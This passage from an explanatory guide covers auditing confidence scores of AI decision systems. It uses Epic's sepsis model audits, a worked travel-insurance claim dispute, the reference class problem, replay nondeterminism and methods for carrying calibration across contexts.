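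The hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, so they couldn't influence treatment. Dutta and colleagues matched the scores to the outcomes of 198,494 hospital visits between March and August 2024. They identified sepsis from the hospital records under three official definitions and reviewed 35 patient records to confirm that their database queries worked. The model version and its settings didn't change during the study.

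| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research; training this model | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The results depended on the definition of sepsis, and the definition with the best AUROC had the worst calibration error. An error of 0.05 is large for a condition as rare as sepsis, even though it is below the insurer's 0.13 for travel claims. Scoring every patient zero would have given a calibration error of only 0.029 under Sepsis-3. The error is high partly because Epic's score isn't meant as a probability, so a 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. Dutta and colleagues call the model's calibration relatively poor.

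Pooling hid a weakness here too. AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all visits, but 0.75 among the 43,247 patients whom the hospitals admitted from the emergency department. About 68% of the visits were by people who went home from there, and very few of them had sepsis. Including so many low-risk patients makes it easier to rank patients correctly.

The threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all visits and 18 for those admissions. At 9, the model flagged 82.4% of sepsis cases, but staff would have had to evaluate 8.7 flagged patients for each one who had sepsis. At 18, it flagged 69.4% of the sepsis cases among those admissions, and staff would have had to evaluate 5.1 flagged patients for each one who had it. Dutta and colleagues also weighed the benefit of finding a case against the harm of a false alarm, and found the model useful only where false alarms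 did little harm.

One subgroup in the audit shows how misleading a score can be when a group has few cases. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions, only one patient had sepsis under the surveillance definition. The AUROC for that group was 0.04, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.05. Dutta and colleagues calculated intervals by *bootstrapping*, which draws new samples from the same data and measures how much the result varies. With one case of sepsis, only the patients without sepsis can vary between samples. The narrow interval therefore gives almost no information about how the model would rank the next obstetric patient with sepsis.

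Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model was only detecting sepsis that doctors already suspected. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC held up when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactic acid test, another common response to suspected sepsis. They conclude that performance did not drop significantly before doctors recognised sepsis, but the lactic acid result makes that conclusion less secure.

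Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, audited the same model at four other US health systems, covering 227,091 visits. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, although each had adjusted the model to its own patients. In this study the alerts were live, and a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could therefore have prompted the orders that made it look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new model started. This is reassuring, but the older model had already been sending alerts, so the comparison doesn't show what the labels would have been without alerts.

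Outside audits can also correct a supplier's figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, while the outside studies gave a combined figure of 0.65.

An auditor also has to decide what counts as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored the same stored predictions in two ways for 31,951 hospital stays. Using the highest score for each patient gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Assessing the predictions hour by hour, on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, lowered the AUROC to 0.62 and raised the false alerts to 24 for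 every true one.

The per-patient method used only the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, but the whole stay for everyone else. Nobody could make that selection in real time, because it depends on knowing when sepsis will begin. The insurer's auditor would make a similar mistake by scoring only the last of the system's three judgements on a claim, made after the decisive document had arrived. If the insurer had already acted on the first judgement, the auditor should score that one.

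## Using the record to examine one disputed decision

Scores for a whole decision context don't show whether the insurer was right to refuse a particular claim. Suppose a customer flew from Madrid to Lisbon in March 2026 to join a cruise, and her flight was so late that she missed the ship. Her policy covers a missed departure if the flight was due to land at least three hours before boarding closed. Her travel agent's invoice listed the landing time as 14:30, and boarding closed two and a half hours later, at 17:00. The system refused the claim with a confidence of 0.95.

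The customer complains that the agent prints all times in Madrid time, an hour ahead of Lisbon. If she is right, her flight was due at 13:30 local time, three and a half hours before boarding closed, and the policy covers her.

### What the entry establishes

The entry names the model build of 11 February and prompt 14, which the auditor can compare with the insurer's list of approved versions. The system had the invoice, a letter from the cruise line and clause 6.3 of the January 2026 policy, and their fingerprints match those of the stored copies. The range flags for claim type, amount and language all read "inside", so nothing marked the input as unusual. The entry also lists the assumption that both times were local. The threshold rule let the system act alone at a confidence of 0.90 or above, so it followed the rule when it sent the refusal without review.

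No employee saw the claim until the complaint arrived two weeks later. According to a second entry, the handler's screen then showed the output, the 0.95 and clause 6.3. The handler upheld the refusal after 40 seconds without opening the invoice.

Such details can matter in court. Eurofound, in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), reports that the court rejected Uber's reliance on human review of automated decisions about drivers because the reviews were only symbolic. An insurer would similarly have trouble relying on its handler's 40-second review.

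The auditor can conclude that the system ran as intended and that the human review was superficial. Neither finding establishes whether the refusal was right, which depends on what "14:30" means on the invoice. Someone has to ask the travel agent. The entry is still useful because the assumption it records shows which fact to check.

### Which claims to compare it with

An ombudsman might ask how often the system is right when its confidence is 0.95. For household claims it is right 96% of the time, but the disputed claim isn't a household claim and belongs to several other groups. The two smaller groups below are invented for this example and leave out the disputed claim.

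| Judgements at 0.95 | Number | Right | Share right | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 6,000 | 5,600 | 93% | 93% to 94% |
| Travel claims | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 77% to 82% |
| Travel claims with an agent's invoice | 60 | 54 | 90% | 80% to 95% |
| Missed departures | 20 | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |

This is the *reference class problem*: one case belongs to several groups, each group gives a different probability, and the data don't determine which group to use. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian boy scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if he counts as an attendee, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. (These particular counts happen to settle the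 matter. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians can only fit among 10 payers if Alfred is one of them. With 11 payers, they would not.)

A common rule, which Roth and Tolbert trace to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the most specific group with reliable data. For the cruise claim, that means using travel claims rather than all claims. Missed departures are more specific, but 20 cases are too few to be reliable, and an auditor who insisted on identical claims would have none. Even with more missed departures on record, the rule wouldn't determine whether to use that group or claims with an agent's invoice, because neither group contains the other.

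The choice is easy to abuse. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on statistics in law, warns that a free choice of group makes statistics manipulable, and proposes choosing with the methods statisticians use to select models. The insurer would like to quote 93%, and the customer's lawyer would prefer 70%. The insurer's best protection against this is that its software recorded the decision context, travel claims, before anyone knew there would be a dispute. The auditor should lead with that group and report the smaller ones next to it, with their counts:

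> The system gave this refusal a confidence of 0.95. Of the 1,000 travel judgements with that confidence, 800 were right. The system was right in 14 of 20 other judgements on missed departures, but 20 cases are too few to show that it does worse on these than on other travel claims. These figures describe groups of claims. Whether the policy covers this claim depends on the local landing time, which the insurer has not yet confirmed.

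The auditor shouldn't write that this refusal has an 80% chance of being right. The 800 correct decisions include payments as well as refusals. The customer has also complained since, and disputed refusals may well be wrong more often than undisputed ones.

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when a system makes many predictions. If two models disagree substantially about many claims, the auditor can use the outcomes of those claims to show that at least one model is wrong, and then improve it. That helps with the insurer's 10,000 judgements but doesn't resolve a dispute over one particular claim.

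### Judging the confidence with hindsight

Suppose the agent confirms that the invoice used Madrid time. Then the refusal was wrong, but this doesn't show that 0.95 was an unreasonable confidence to give in March, because even a well-calibrated system is sometimes wrong at 0.95.

The auditor should check what information the system had when it made the decision. If the invoice had a footnote saying "all times are Madrid time", the system missed evidence in the file, and its high confidence was a mistake. If the customer first mentioned the time zone in her complaint, the refusal is easier to defend based on the file, although the flight did cross a time zone. The insurer could give the March file to several assessors who don't know the outcome and ask them how likely it is that the policy covers the claim. If most of them want to confirm the local time first, a confidence of 0.95 was too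 high for that evidence.

The auditor also knows that a confidence of 0.95 is too high for travel claims in general, but that finding comes from the 1,000 judgements and would hold even if this refusal had been right. Whether the insurer was at fault depends partly on when it learned of this overconfidence. If an audit in January had already found that only 80% of such judgements were right, the insurer should not have left the threshold at 0.90 in March.

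### Whether a confidence value is audit evidence

Some critics think the 0.95 confidence score should play almost no role in an audit. *When Confidence Scores Lie* (2026), from Kognitos, a company that sells rule-based automation, makes the fullest version of this argument. It argues that an auditor who asks why the system refused a claim wants to know which rule it applied to which facts, whereas a confidence score describes the model's internal state. It adds that a model can be 94% confident in a decision that is plainly wrong.

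US credit law supports part of this. Under Regulation B, a lender who refuses an applicant must give specific reasons, and saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score is not enough. In a sample refusal notice from the CFPB, the consumer finance regulator, the lender tells applicants that they scored too few points and then lists the reasons, such as insufficient credit experience.

EU law is similar. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises its ruling that a customer who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment was entitled to an explanation of which of her personal data the assessment used and how. Sending her only the algorithm would not be enough.

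"We were 95% confident" would be no better as a reason for refusing the cruise claim than a credit score would be, even though a credit score predicts what a customer will do and a confidence value estimates whether the system's own output is right.

The confidence value is still evidence about the process, because it determined that nobody would check the refusal. COSO, whose framework many companies use for financial controls, lists confidence scores among the records that can affect conclusions about a control in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). In one of its examples, an AI agent posts accounting entries automatically only above a validated confidence threshold. Any change to the threshold needs approval from several people and a later check of sampled entries. An auditor would need the stored scores to audit this control.

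Once an auditor has compared the confidence values with outcomes in one decision context, the values are also evidence about error rates in that context. The count of 200 wrong judgements among 1,000 is based on what happened with the claims and customers, so it holds whatever was happening inside the model.

A record of the rule can't replace a record of confidence. For the cruise claim, the rule record would read, "Clause 6.3 requires three hours; the documents show two and a half; not covered." That applies the right rule correctly to the recorded times, but the refusal is wrong if 14:30 was Madrid time. Kognitos itself accepts confidence as supporting evidence beside a rule, and its product logs confidence in the quality of data taken from documents. An auditor needs both records because the rule gives the grounds for this refusal, and the scored confidence values show how often similar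 refusals and payments are wrong.

### Running the claim again

The auditor can also *replay* the decision by sending the stored input to the model again. The input has to include everything the model received, such as the prompt and the retrieved clauses, because the search tool may find different clauses today.

The new answer may still differ from the old one. Models usually choose tokens partly at random. Fixing the seed, the starting number for the random generator, can make those choices repeatable, but it doesn't remove differences that arise in the server. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a hosted model may process a request together with other customers' requests, and the size of this batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, which may change which of two almost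 equally likely tokens the model chooses.

Servers also save the calculations for text they have already processed and reuse them when another request begins the same way. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), researchers sent requests one at a time, so batching couldn't affect the results. Repeated requests produced identical outputs when the server didn't reuse calculations, but the outputs could change when it did. An insurer that puts the same policy wording at the start of every request may well have this problem.

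*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these small differences had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is undecided. An organisation that runs its own model can make it repeat its outputs exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of a small open model by making its calculations independent of batch size. This reduced the amount of text the server could process by about 61.5%.

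With a hosted model, the auditor should run the claim many times. Suppose the model refuses it in 46 of 50 runs and finds it covered in the other four. The refusal was then typical of this system on this input, with a true refusal rate between 81% and 97%. If the model had refused it in only 26 runs, the customer could fairly say that the decision was about as likely to go the other way.

All 46 runs may have read 14:30 as Lisbon time, so their agreement doesn't make the refusal right. The auditor can learn more from the evidence test described earlier. If only two of 50 runs refuse the claim when the landing time is changed to 13:30, that time was probably decisive, and the insurer can tell the customer so. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that companies could explain decisions this way, by telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

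The insurer can replay the decision only while the supplier keeps the build of 11 February available. Suppliers may also change a model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. OpenAI provides a "system fingerprint" that helps customers notice such changes, and an insurer using its models should store the fingerprint with each entry.

A newer model can give a second opinion on the cruise claim, but its answer isn't evidence of what the old model would have done. The insurer should run the replays on the old model as soon as a customer complains, because that model may no longer be available by the time a dispute reaches court.

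### When another organisation holds the evidence

Many organisations would have a less complete entry than the one for the cruise claim. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis of EU law, that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The company using the system, its software provider and the model's developer may each hold part of that evidence. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds. For the cruise claim, such a log would show the invoice and the words "not covered", but not which policy edition the system had used or why nobody had reviewed the refusal.

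Two European cases about credit scores involved this kind of split. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, the German credit agency SCHUFA produced a score, and a bank employee relied heavily on it when refusing a loan. The court held in 2023 that producing such a score can itself count as an automated decision, which brings the agency under the EU's rules on those decisions.

In the phone contract case, the phone company refused the customer, but the credit assessment firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, held the details of the scoring. The firm gave her information indicating that her credit standing was very good, although its actual assessment had led to the refusal. The court ruled that a firm that considers such details a trade secret must give them to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

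People may also be able to get the stored scores themselves. Drivers for the ride-hailing company Ola asked for their data, including the company's "fraud probability score". WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Ola to grant the requests, and held that the information must be complete enough for drivers to understand or challenge a decision. An insurer should therefore expect a customer to see the 0.95 one day and ask what it meant.

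A court may also ask how an AI program works and how it was reviewed. In a US health insurance dispute, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used an AI program, nH Predict, to deny coverage for medical care. The company disputes that the program makes coverage decisions. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to produce documents on how the program works, what it was designed to achieve and how an internal AI board reviewed it, and to identify employees involved in the refusals. The company doesn't have to produce the program's data, rules or source code, which the court considered irrelevant to the remaining contract claims.

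Those claims depend on whether clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, as the company's coverage documents stated. Records of what employees saw and did could therefore matter more in that case than how the model works internally.

An insurer that depends on a supplier should settle access to evidence in the contract. The contract can require the supplier to identify the exact model version with every answer, give notice before retiring a version, and keep copies of requests for as long as disputes usually last. It can also require the supplier to help the insurer respond to a court or regulator, since the insurer can't hand over documents it has never held.

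## Carrying findings from one decision context to another

Suppose the insurer had audited only its household claims. It would have found that 4% of judgements with a confidence of 0.95 were wrong, and so expected about 40 errors among the 1,000 travel judgements with the same confidence, when there were actually 200. The household figures were accurate, but the finding didn't hold for travel claims, even though the same model produced both sets of confidence values.

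Organisations often have to rely on findings from elsewhere because they have no outcomes yet for a new setting. For example, a hospital may buy a model that the supplier tested on other hospitals' patients, or a company may extend a system from one product to another. Whether those findings still hold depends on how the two settings differ.

### What can differ

*Distribution shift* occurs when people use a system on cases or in conditions that differ from those in its assessment. Researchers usually describe it with three quantities: X is the whole case, such as a claim file; S is the confidence value; and Y is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. P(X) is how common each kind of case is, and P(Y given X) is how often the system is right on a given kind of case.

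| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of cases | P(Y given X) | More travellers send letters in Portuguese, but the system reads each letter as well or as badly as before |
| Label shift | P(Y), the base rate | P(X given Y) | Sepsis is more common at one hospital than at another, but patients who have it look alike at both (Y is 1 if the patient has sepsis) |
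| Conditional shift | P(Y given X) | Possibly everything else | The insurer rewrites clause 4.5, so the same file now needs a different answer |

Covariate shift can worsen calibration even if the system treats each kind of case as it did before. In the earlier example, among claims given a confidence of 0.95, the system was right on 60% of those with foreign-language letters and 88.6% of the rest. Claims with such letters made up 30% of this group, so the system was right on 80% overall. If their share rose to 50%, it would be right on only 74%, still with a confidence of 0.95.

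The insurer has outcomes for both contexts, and they show that label shift explains only part of the fall from 96% to 80%. Household claims have 7.5 right judgements for every wrong one across all confidence values, and travel claims have 2.4, about a third as many. At 0.95, the household ratio is 24 to 1. If only the base rate had changed, that ratio would have fallen in the same proportion, to 7.6 to 1, and 88% of the travel judgements at 0.95 would have been right. The true figure is 80%, so something else changed too. The system gave a confidence of 0.95 to 34% of its wrong travel judgements, compared with 21% of its wrong household judgements.

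A change of workflow can cause any of these shifts without a new product or a new kind of customer. If the insurer starts paying small claims without using the system, the system will handle only the larger claims, which are probably harder. If the insurer starts asking customers for medical records at the start, the system will assess more complete files.

A new model version can change both the judgements and the confidence values even when the claims stay the same. As with a change of prompt, the old outcomes don't show how often the new version's judgements will be right when their confidence is 0.95.

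### Estimating accuracy without new outcomes

Several methods estimate accuracy in a new context from the confidence values logged there, without using outcomes from that context. Some also use outcomes from the old context. The insurer can test these methods on its travel claims because it knows the actual accuracy there, 70.5%.

The simplest method is to average the confidence values. For household claims this gives 86.9%, close to the true accuracy of 88.3%. For travel claims it gives 83.5%, which is 13 points too high. The method assumes that average confidence matches accuracy, which the insurer doesn't know in a new context. Its success on household claims would have encouraged the insurer to trust the method.

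*Thresholded confidence* adjusts for a system's overconfidence or underconfidence in the old context. The analyst finds the confidence cut-off at which the share of old outputs at or above it equals the share that were right. The share of new outputs at or above the same cut-off is the estimate of accuracy in the new context. About 88% of household judgements were right and 87.5% had a confidence of at least 0.80, so 0.80 is the closest cut-off that the three confidence grades allow. Among travel judgements, 80% had a confidence of at least 0.80, so their estimated accuracy is 80%. This assumes that the same cut-off matches accuracy in both contexts.

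*Importance weighting* reuses the old outcomes but counts each one more heavily if its kind of case is more common in the new context:

weight = share of this kind in the new context / share of this kind in the old context

The insurer can group cases by confidence value. The 0.95 group contains 50% of travel judgements and 62.5% of household judgements, so each household outcome in that group gets a weight of 50 / 62.5 = 0.8. The weights at 0.80 and 0.60 are 1.2 and 1.6. The weighted number of right household judgements is 0.8 × 4,800 + 1.2 × 1,640 + 1.6 × 620 = 6,800 out of 8,000, or 85%. This estimate of travel accuracy would be correct if each confidence value corresponded to the same accuracy in both contexts.

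Weighting by the content of the claims instead would relax that assumption, but it would also assume that every kind of travel claim occurs among the household claims. Household files contain no missed flights, so no weighting of their outcomes can provide evidence about missed flights.

A base-rate correction assumes label shift. Among household claims, 68.0% of right judgements and 21.3% of wrong ones had a confidence of 0.95. If the same percentages held for travel claims, where half of all judgements are at 0.95, the share right would be a in

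0.680a + 0.213(1 − a) = 0.50

which gives 61%.

| Method | Estimate for travel claims | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 83.5% | Confidence is right on average in the new context |
| Thresholded confidence | 80% | The same cut-off matches accuracy in both contexts |
| Importance weighting by confidence | 85% | Each confidence value is right equally often in both |
| Base-rate correction | 61% | Right and wrong outputs have the same spread of confidence values in both |
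| Actual outcomes | 70.5% | |

Three estimates are too high and one is too low. The wide spread is a warning sign, but an analyst without travel outcomes couldn't tell which estimate to believe. Close agreement wouldn't have shown that the estimates were accurate either, since the first three methods all fail if the system is overconfident only on travel claims.

### Why the new context needs its own outcomes

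A better formula cannot remove this problem. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this with two imaginary worlds. In both, the new context contains only one kind of case, and the system gives every case the same confidence. A quarter of the outputs are right in one world and three quarters in the other. Without outcomes, the two logs are identical, so any method must report the same confidence q in both. If q is 0.5, the calibration error is 0.25 in each world, and any other value makes the error larger in one of them.

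The proof applies to every method and to models of any ability, but it assumes that the new context may differ from the old one in any way. Afrin and Shihab also prove that importance weighting gives the right answer on average if the weights are exact, P(Y given X) is the same in both contexts, and every kind of case in the new context also occurs in the old one. So an organisation can do without outcomes from the new context if it can defend assumptions like these. The insurer would find that hard, because it would have to argue that its system is as good at reading travel policies as household ones.

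They also show that calibration error is always at least as large as the difference between accuracy and mean confidence, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in that difference but not in the calibration error. For travel claims both are 0.13, because confidence exceeds accuracy in every band.

From this they derive a limit that starts with the drop in accuracy between two contexts:

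calibration error in the new context ≥ change in accuracy − change in mean confidence − old gap between accuracy and mean confidence

All three terms on the right are absolute values. For the insurer, accuracy fell by 0.1775 from household to travel claims, mean confidence fell by 0.034, and the household gap was 0.014. Subtracting the last two figures from the first gives 0.13 again. A fall in accuracy does not harm calibration if confidence falls by the same amount, but this system's confidence fell much less than its accuracy.

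This lower limit can be zero even when calibration has become much worse. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives half of its outputs a confidence of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. In a new context, the outputs at 0.25 are right 75% of the time and those at 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is still 50% and mean confidence is still 0.5, so an auditor who compared only these overall figures would see no change. The limit is zero, but the calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.5.

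### A test of 1,176 transfers

Afrin and Shihab also measured how well recalibration formulas carry over between domains. Each of 13 AI judges read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then rated how correct that model's answer was from 0 to 1. There were 40 questions in each of eight domains, including mathematics, reading comprehension, summarising and computer code. For every judge and every ordered pair of domains, they fitted formulas in the first domain and tested them in the second, which gave 728 transfers. Repeating the test for eight of the judges with a second model's answers added 448.

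They compared two common kinds of formula. *Temperature scaling* has one adjustable number, T. It converts each confidence value to odds, raises the odds to the power 1/T, and converts them back. When T = 2, it takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1. The square root of 19 is 4.36, so the adjusted confidence is 0.81. The same calculation turns 0.80 into 0.67 and 0.60 into 0.55. The insurer's travel judgements at these confidence levels were right 80%, 65% and 55% of the time, so setting T to 2 would cut their calibration error from 0.13 to about 0.01.

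*Platt scaling* has a second adjustable number, which multiplies all the odds and so moves every value up or down. This lets it fit more patterns, but the number can also reflect how often answers are right in one domain, say 80% of the time, and then be applied in a domain where only 30% are right.

The table shows the results for the first eight judges and the first set of answers. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement, and the harm rate is the share of transfers in which the formula gave a worse Brier score than the judge's original values.

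| Formula | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Another domain | −0.147 | 0.13 |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 0.09 |
| Platt scaling | Another domain | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.136 | 0.12 |

Afrin and Shihab highlight the contrast between harm rates of 0.09 for local temperature scaling and 0.34 for transferred Platt scaling, which differ in both the formula and the source of the labels. Local labels lowered the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12 with Platt scaling, but only from 0.13 to 0.09 with temperature scaling, where the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. An organisation that has to borrow a formula should therefore probably borrow one with a single adjustable number, such as temperature scaling.

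Transferred formulas did worse on the stronger judges. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose original values were better, transferred Platt scaling did harm in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model, it worsened the average Brier score by 0.052. Platt scaling fitted on 16 local labels improved the score by the same amount and did no harm in any of the 56 transfers. One frontier model is weak evidence for a trend, but a transferred formula plausibly has more room to make the values worse when they are good to begin with.

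The methods that use no local outcomes mostly failed. Importance weighting gave the same average Brier score as no weighting, 0.362. A simple program could identify a question's domain almost perfectly from its wording, so the domains hardly overlapped. In simulated data with overlapping domains, the weights improved the score from 0.324 to 0.256, as expected in theory. A base-rate correction helped when the researchers simulated pure label shift, but it was harmful in 49% of transfers between the real domains.

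The change in accuracy was also a poor warning sign. Its correlation with the effect of transferred Platt scaling was 0.25, with a range that included zero, and 0.09 on the second model's answers. The first correlation would have been 0.44 if the researchers had used the same labels to measure the change in accuracy and to score the result, which shows that shared labels can exaggerate a finding. The judge's Brier score on 16 local answers better predicted its performance on the rest.

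Afrin and Shihab then turned their limit on calibration error into a formal test, which rejects a formula if its calibration error must exceed a tolerance even after a generous allowance for sampling error. With 16 local labels, the test rejected nothing. In simulations with 1,024 labels from each domain and a tolerance of 0.10, it rejected only 13% of the formulas it should have, because the allowance is about 0.33 even with that many labels. The insurer's gap of 0.13 is smaller than the allowance, so the test would not detect it.

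An auditor who already has travel outcomes doesn't need to use household accuracy, because 200 random checks are enough to reveal the overconfidence, as shown earlier.

Recalibration can also make decisions worse if the threshold stays the same. The researchers accepted answers with confidence of at least 0.5 and assigned a penalty of 0.5 to each answer left undecided. Platt formulas fitted on all the other domains lowered many confidence values below the threshold, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

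Twelve of the 13 judges were small models, and some often failed to give a readable number. Each transfer was scored on only 24 answers, so the averages are much more reliable than any single result. The effects may well be larger or smaller for current frontier models, but the two-world proof doesn't depend on the experiment.

### Where confidence has carried over

Other studies had more success with formulas fitted on different questions. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a system that adjusts a model's confidence with Platt scaling and then rewrites the answer with hedges such as "probably" to match. They tested it on five models and three question sets, and measured how confident the rewritten answers sounded to other models. When they took the original confidence from agreement among repeated answers, formulas fitted on the same question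 set reduced calibration error by 45% to 59% on average, and formulas fitted on a different set reduced it by 30% to 62%.

Borrowed formulas sometimes beat local ones. Yeh and colleagues explain that this happens when confidence is only slightly off in the new set, which gives a local formula little to learn from, and when both sets err in the same direction. The insurer's two contexts err in opposite directions. Its household confidence values are slightly too low, so a household formula would raise 0.95 to 0.96, 0.80 to 0.82 and 0.60 to 0.62. On travel claims, where the values are already too high, this would increase the calibration error from 0.13 to 0.145.

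Transfer can also work for most targets and fail badly for a few. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, described earlier, used 4,989 stored runs by ten coding agents on 500 programming tasks. Early predictions let an operator stop a run early and save money. The audit trained the predictor on eight agents, applied it unchanged to the other two, and repeated this for all 45 pairs. Because both agents in a pair had the same predictor, differences between them couldn't come from its training.

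After a correction for base rates, the typical difference in calibration within a pair was 1.8 percentage points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure. Both were below the five points set in advance as the sign of a broad problem. Two gaps were much larger. Predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were about 14 points too confident, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 11 points too confident. Both gaps persisted with different training agents, tasks and thresholds.

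An average across agents would have hidden the overconfidence in predictions for GPT-5 mini. Before the base-rate correction, confident predictions of success were about two points too high across all ten agents. For GPT-5 mini, these predictions had an average confidence of 97%, but only 78% were right. An operator who relied on the ten-agent average would have stopped many of GPT-5 mini's runs in the false belief that they would succeed.

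The audit couldn't establish whether these failures were specific to the two agents or to that set of tasks. On a second set, the predictor made no confident predictions of success for GPT-5 mini, and its 45 predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were too few to settle the question. The confidence values also came from an outside predictor, not from the agents themselves. The audit recommends checking the predictor directly on each new agent before letting the predictor stop runs.

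A predictor's training data may affect how well it works in other kinds of decision. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small predictor, CoCal, on the internal state of the model Qwen3-8B while that model was learning mathematics, so its training data included the model's early mistakes as well as its later successes. They then tested CoCal on factual questions without retraining it, and compared it with a similar predictor trained only on the finished model and with two methods described earlier that train the model to state its own confidence.

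| Method | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| CoCal | 0.103 | 0.104 |
| Similar predictor, trained afterwards | 0.120 | 0.176 |
| Stated confidence, one combined reward (Damani and colleagues) | 0.105 | 0.354 |
| Stated confidence, separate rewards (Ma and colleagues) | 0.139 | 0.483 |

The first and third methods were about equally well calibrated on mathematics, so a test on mathematics alone wouldn't have shown which would stay calibrated on other questions. The model was right on 64% of the mathematics problems and 31% of the factual questions, and CoCal's confidence fell by roughly as much. CoCal was underconfident on one of the five factual sets, with an error of 0.143 that its average doesn't show. It also got worse at separating right from wrong answers. In a version trained on slightly different targets, AUROC fell from 0.896 to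 0.726.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, had less success with a predictor that reads a model's internal state before the model answers. With 500 training examples, the predictor carried over to new question sets of the same kind, such as from two sets of factual questions to a third, with a calibration error about 0.03 lower than a simpler predictor's. It failed to carry over between factual recall, logic and mathematics, where its average calibration error was between 0.56 and 0.63 and did not improve steadily with more training examples. Kale had balanced the questions so that between 35% and 65% of the answers were right, so always stating 0.5 would have given an error of at most 0.15.

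CoCal had several advantages over Kale's predictor. It read the model's internal state after the answer rather than before, and it was trained on about 40,000 problems rather than a few hundred. The studies also used different questions and mostly different models, so comparing them doesn't show which advantage made the difference. Probes like these don't work with hosted models.

### The Epic sepsis model

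The best-known case of a finding that didn't carry over is the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals installed. In 2021, a team led by Andrew Wong published an outside test of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. In their later study of the second version, Wong and colleagues cite that test and three others as evidence that the original had poor discrimination and calibration.

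The results varied widely between hospitals. According to Tuttle and colleagues, AUROC in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Patel and colleagues combined results for 922,754 cases into the average of 0.65 mentioned earlier, but they estimate that 99.7% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. A hospital could therefore learn little from the average about how well the model would perform on its own patients.

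Wong and colleagues suggest several causes, including the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the predictor's usefulness depends on how quickly doctors at a particular hospital order them. A difference in workflow could therefore change how the model's score relates to the outcome.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. All four health systems in the later study did so, and the new version performed better than the old one at each of them, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Performance still varied between sites after local adjustment. When each site used the threshold that flagged 60% of its sepsis cases, 13% of flagged patients at the University of Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University.

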